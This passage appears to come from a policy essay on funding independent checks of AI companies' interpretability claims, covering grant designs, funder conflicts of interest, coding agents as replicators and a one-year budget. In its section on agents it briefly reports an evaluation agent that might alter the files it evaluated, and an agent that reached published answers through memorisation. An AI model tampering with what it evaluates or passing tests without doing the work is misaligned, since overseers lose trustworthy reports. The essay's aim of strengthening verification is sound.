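A check on an open-weight model is more like the economics project than the cancer one. The checker can download the exact model, and an experiment takes hours instead of the months a tumour needs to grow. The original code is often public too.

When the claim is about a company's own model, the checker lacks the most important material, the model itself, and can't copy it the way the cancer team copied its plasmid. Checkers usually use a substitute such as Qwen, but the cancer project shows the problem with substitutes. For a study of a drug's effect on Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, the team could not get all the original cell lines and proposed others. Reviewers approved the design without objection. After the replication found no significant effect, they said the different cell lines might be the reason and asked the team to call the result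 "inconclusive". The team refused, but listed the cell lines as a testable explanation.

A company could easily respond the same way to an unwelcome result on Qwen. Before paying for the experiment, the funder should ask the company in writing whether it would accept a negative result on that model as evidence against its claim. If the company says no and gives a good reason, the checker can look for a better substitute. If it won't accept any substitute, the money is better spent on negotiating access or on a different claim.

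Speed also matters more than it did in cancer biology. A finding about a tumour is still worth checking after 197 weeks, but a company may have replaced its model several times by then.

### Matching the grant to the claim

| Form of grant | Claims it suits | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Standing team | Claims that need a long search, such as that a circuit is complete | The team drifts towards easy claims or avoids upsetting companies whose access it needs |
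| Small fast grants | Feature labels and new methods that anyone can test on an open model | Several people run the same basic test and nobody checks their code |
| Prize | Claims that a single counterexample would refute | Entrants report only successes, so a prize that nobody wins is hard to interpret |
| Design reviewed before results | Slow or contested tests, such as audits of models with planted flaws | Approval comes after the company has replaced the model |
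| Joint test by critic and author | Disputes about what a label or phrase means | The two sides stall or agree only on a test that neither can lose |

A standing team can reuse its code and experience. Experience matters because the Institute for Replication's more experienced coders found fewer results robust, probably because they were better at spotting weak ones, so a beginner who confirms a claim may have missed a problem.

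A very small grant can be enough to fund some checks. The institute runs one-day events called replication games, in which teams of three to five people check a paper they chose about three weeks earlier. By late 2025 it had held 80 games with more than 3,500 researchers. A funder could run similar events to check published circuits in small open models. A day is enough to rerun the code and try some new prompts, but probably not to search for backup components.

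Prizes work best when a winning entry is easy to verify. For example, a funder could offer $20,000 to the first person who finds a group of components whose removal makes a published circuit and the full model differ by more than an agreed amount. But if ten equally good teams enter, each can expect to win $2,000 on average, which pays for only 20 hours of work at $100 an hour. If nobody wins, the circuit may be complete or the prize may have been too small. The funder could also pay entrants a small fee for a log of every group they tried, since a thorough search that finds nothing is evidence in the circuit's favour.

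The best-known way to review a design before results exist is the Registered Report. A journal reviews the question and the method, and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. Errington and colleagues cite a comparison in which 56% of the main results in 71 Registered Reports were negative, against 4% in 152 ordinary papers. Researchers may choose the format for riskier ideas, but such a big gap suggests that many negative results otherwise go unpublished. Some funders, including the Children's Tumor Foundation, have joined with journals so that one review decides both the grant and the publication.

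The cancer project used Registered Reports for all its replications, and getting from a chosen paper to an approved design took an average of 49 weeks. AI models can be replaced faster than that. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 within about five months of each other. A funder can keep most of the benefit of reviewing designs in advance by paying two reviewers to comment on a short plan within two weeks. The plan should also specify who may change it, because 51 of the 76 cancer experiments that began needed changes even though experts had approved the protocol.

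Joint tests would suit Goodfire's claim that most neurons have one main job, because the company and its critics disagree about what counts as a job. To prevent stalling, the funder could give the two sides perhaps six weeks to agree. If they don't, the critic would run the test alone and publish the company's objections next to the results. A joint test would help much less with the dispute over Anthropic's global workspace, because the critics there mostly accept the measurements.

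### Conflicts of interest

Several philanthropists who might pay for checks have invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led the company's first large funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Coefficient Giving's money through their foundation, Good Ventures.

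Moskovitz has reportedly moved a large Anthropic holding into a nonprofit vehicle. This stops him profiting personally from those shares, but his philanthropy would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well. I'd guess that personal ties matter more than the shares, because one failed steering vector would hardly change Anthropic's value.

 Holden Karnofsky, for example, helped found Coefficient Giving's predecessor and went to work at Anthropic in 2025.

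The OpenAI Foundation has a closer tie, since it controls OpenAI and gets its wealth from the company, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs its AI resilience programme. Taylor's announcement of the programme sets out no safeguard for grants that test OpenAI's own claims. The foundation could create one by giving a lump sum to an outside body that chooses which claims to test and publishes the results without needing the foundation's approval.

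A stake in one company can also make a funder too eager to test that company's rivals. An Anthropic investor who pays only for checks on OpenAI and Google DeepMind has a conflict of interest even if every check is sound. Funders can reduce both problems by agreeing in advance on a list of claims from several companies and paying the whole grant before any results arrive.

Checkers have conflicts of interest too. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but a company that dislikes its conclusions could still decline to renew its access. Job prospects create a subtler conflict, because a researcher on a one-year contract will be looking for work by about the ninth month, and the most likely employers include the companies whose claims the researcher is checking. A ban on applying to those companies is only fair if the funder also pays for a few months of job hunting after the contract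 ends.

Companies sometimes commission reviews of their own work, as Anthropic did for its global workspace paper. Dehaene and Naccache talked several times with one of the paper's researchers while writing their review. They put their remarks on later findings in italics, an easy and useful safeguard that lets readers see what Anthropic added after the reviewers' first draft. A company could make such reviews more convincing by also stating how many people it invited and how many declined.

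### What coding agents can check

Rerunning an author's code is the easiest check to automate. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) apply an AI-assisted workflow to a sample of 384 political science studies. The workflow fetches the materials, runs the code and compares the output with the published tables.

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a harder task. They received the data and a description of the methods from 48 social science papers, but not the code or results, and had to write the analysis themselves. Depending on the system, 75–91% of the coefficients had the same sign as the original, compared with 68% if the agents had always guessed "positive". For the best system, over 80% of coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the published value.

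People had already verified that all 48 papers were reproducible, so an agent's failure to reproduce one was not evidence against it. Many failures came from vague descriptions of the methods, and others from the agents' own mistakes. As with audits, when most results are sound, most of the mismatches an agent reports may be false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 results are wrong. If an agent reports a mismatch for nine of those 10 and for 20% of the 90 sound ones, 18 of its 27 reports are false alarms.

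The agents were also inconsistent. When Kohler and colleagues repeated runs with the same system, 25–32% of the paired coefficients differed by more than 1.96 standard errors. Another AI system tried to explain each discrepancy, but human auditors confirmed its judgment of who was at fault in only 33 of 49 cases and were unsure about ten of the others. A funder should have a person check any mistake an agent attributes to a researcher before accusing the researcher of it.

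In interpretability, *The Story is Not the Science* gives the most encouraging results. Its evaluation agent examined 30 research outputs, ten of them by humans. It caught 67 of the 87 failures that human evaluators had found and reported another 51 that they had missed. The human evaluators averaged 2.2 hours per output. The agent's agreement with them was above 80% when it could run the code, but fell to about 45% when it could only read.

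There are reasons to discount these figures. The human evaluators were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them assessed each output. The agent also ran three times, and an item failed overall if any run failed it, which finds more problems but also raises more false alarms. During development, the researchers noticed that the agent might alter the files it was evaluating, so they restricted its access.

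Agents can also get the published answer without doing the research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the components of six known circuits and asked what each component does. Its answers seemed competitive with those of human experts. But the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses, and it could guess others from superficial clues. A simpler system that read a fixed batch of results did about as well as the agent that designed its own experiments.

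Disagreement with the published answer was also hard to interpret, because the published answer could be wrong. Earlier researchers had labelled one component of a small model a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 texts and found that the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases, so an agent that correctly rejected the label would have lost marks.

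Evaluators can prevent memorised answers by giving the agent a version of the model trained from a different random seed, so that the published component numbers no longer apply. Stronger models have come out since these studies, so error rates are probably lower now, but these models may also have memorised more papers.

People still need to write the claim, decide what would refute it, and read the code behind every reported failure. They should also recheck a random sample of the passes. If they recheck 20 and find no mistakes, up to about 14% of all the passes could still be wrong.

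### A one-year plan for two people

The following plan is for a standing team that has outsiders review its designs. All the figures are assumptions. Two people working 46 weeks each provide 92 person-weeks.

| Work | Number | Person-weeks each | Processor-hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick checks on open models | 8 | 3 | 250 |
| Deep checks on open models | 3 | 12 | 2,000 |
| Check on a company's own model | 1 | 16 | Company provides |
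| Choosing claims and negotiating access | – | 6 in total | – |
| Reserve | – | 10 in total | 2,000 in total |

A quick check might compare a steering vector with random directions, and a deep one might search for components that a circuit leaves out. Three person-weeks is close to the 13 working days that the Institute for Replication's teams needed on average, although those teams had more people and better documentation.

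Two of the quick checks should test the team itself. An outside researcher would prepare two unpublished studies, one sound and one with a hidden flaw, and the team would not know which was which. That leaves ten checks of real company claims.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two researchers at $200,000 each, including taxes and benefits | $400,000 |
| Three months' pay for both after the year ends | $100,000 |
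| 10,000 processor-hours at $4 | $40,000 |
| Coding agents | $15,000 |
| Two outside reviewers per check, ten hours each at $100 an hour | $24,000 |
| Legal and administrative help | $25,000 |
| Preparing the two test studies | $10,000 |
| Reserve | $90,000 |
| Total | $704,000 |

The total is about $70,000 per real claim. Most of it is pay, and computing is less than 6%, so cheaper processors would hardly change the budget. A quick check costs about $14,000 in salary and computing, and a deep one about $60,000. A funder with less money should therefore cut deep checks first, except any that a safety decision depends on.

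The cancer project's costs doubled and it finished only about a quarter of its experiments. At that rate this team would finish three checks, so it should start with the most important claims. In the first week, it should also ask the company for access to its model. If the company hasn't agreed by the end of the fourth month, the team should use the 16 weeks for another deep check on an open model and publicly report that it asked for access.

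Before each check, the team would post the exact claim, the model, the measure, and the results that would count as "held", "overstated", "refuted" or "inconclusive". If the company needs some details kept secret, an outside reviewer could hold the plan until publication. The team would publish every result, positive or null, within eight weeks of finishing the experiments, and would also list abandoned checks with the reasons. For a refutation, the team member who didn't do the work would also repeat the main result with new code.

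The original researchers would get two weeks to comment on the design and three weeks to reply to the draft report. Their reply would appear unedited next to the report. They could correct mistakes but couldn't delay publication, except for a short, fixed period if the report revealed a way to attack a system in use. The outside reviewers, who could not be employees of either side, would settle any dispute about whether the team had followed its plan.

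The Institute for Replication's experience suggests that a right of reply is worth the time. About 95% of the authors it contacted responded, and around two-thirds of its checkers said the exchange had improved their report. Brodeur and colleagues found that disagreements remained for only 23% of the papers. Companies may be less cooperative than academics when a product is at stake.

The funder shouldn't judge the team by how many claims it refutes, since that would reward it for choosing weak claims and testing them unfairly. Ten checks would also be too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. If three of the ten claims failed, the true rate among similar claims could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

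The funder could better judge the team by whether it published at least 10 of the 12 checks, caught the planted flaw, approved the sound study, and kept to its posted plans. The funder could also ask a few informed outsiders to predict each result in advance. If they were confident and right every time, people learned little from the checks.

The hardest measure is whether anyone acted on the results. Before each check, the funder should ask the company what it would do if the claim failed, and six months after publication it should ask what the company did. Changing a monitor, rewording a claim or dropping it from a risk report would count, as would another developer adopting a method because it passed. If none of the ten checks leads to any action of this kind, the funder should choose different claims or get firmer commitments from companies before it pays for a second year.
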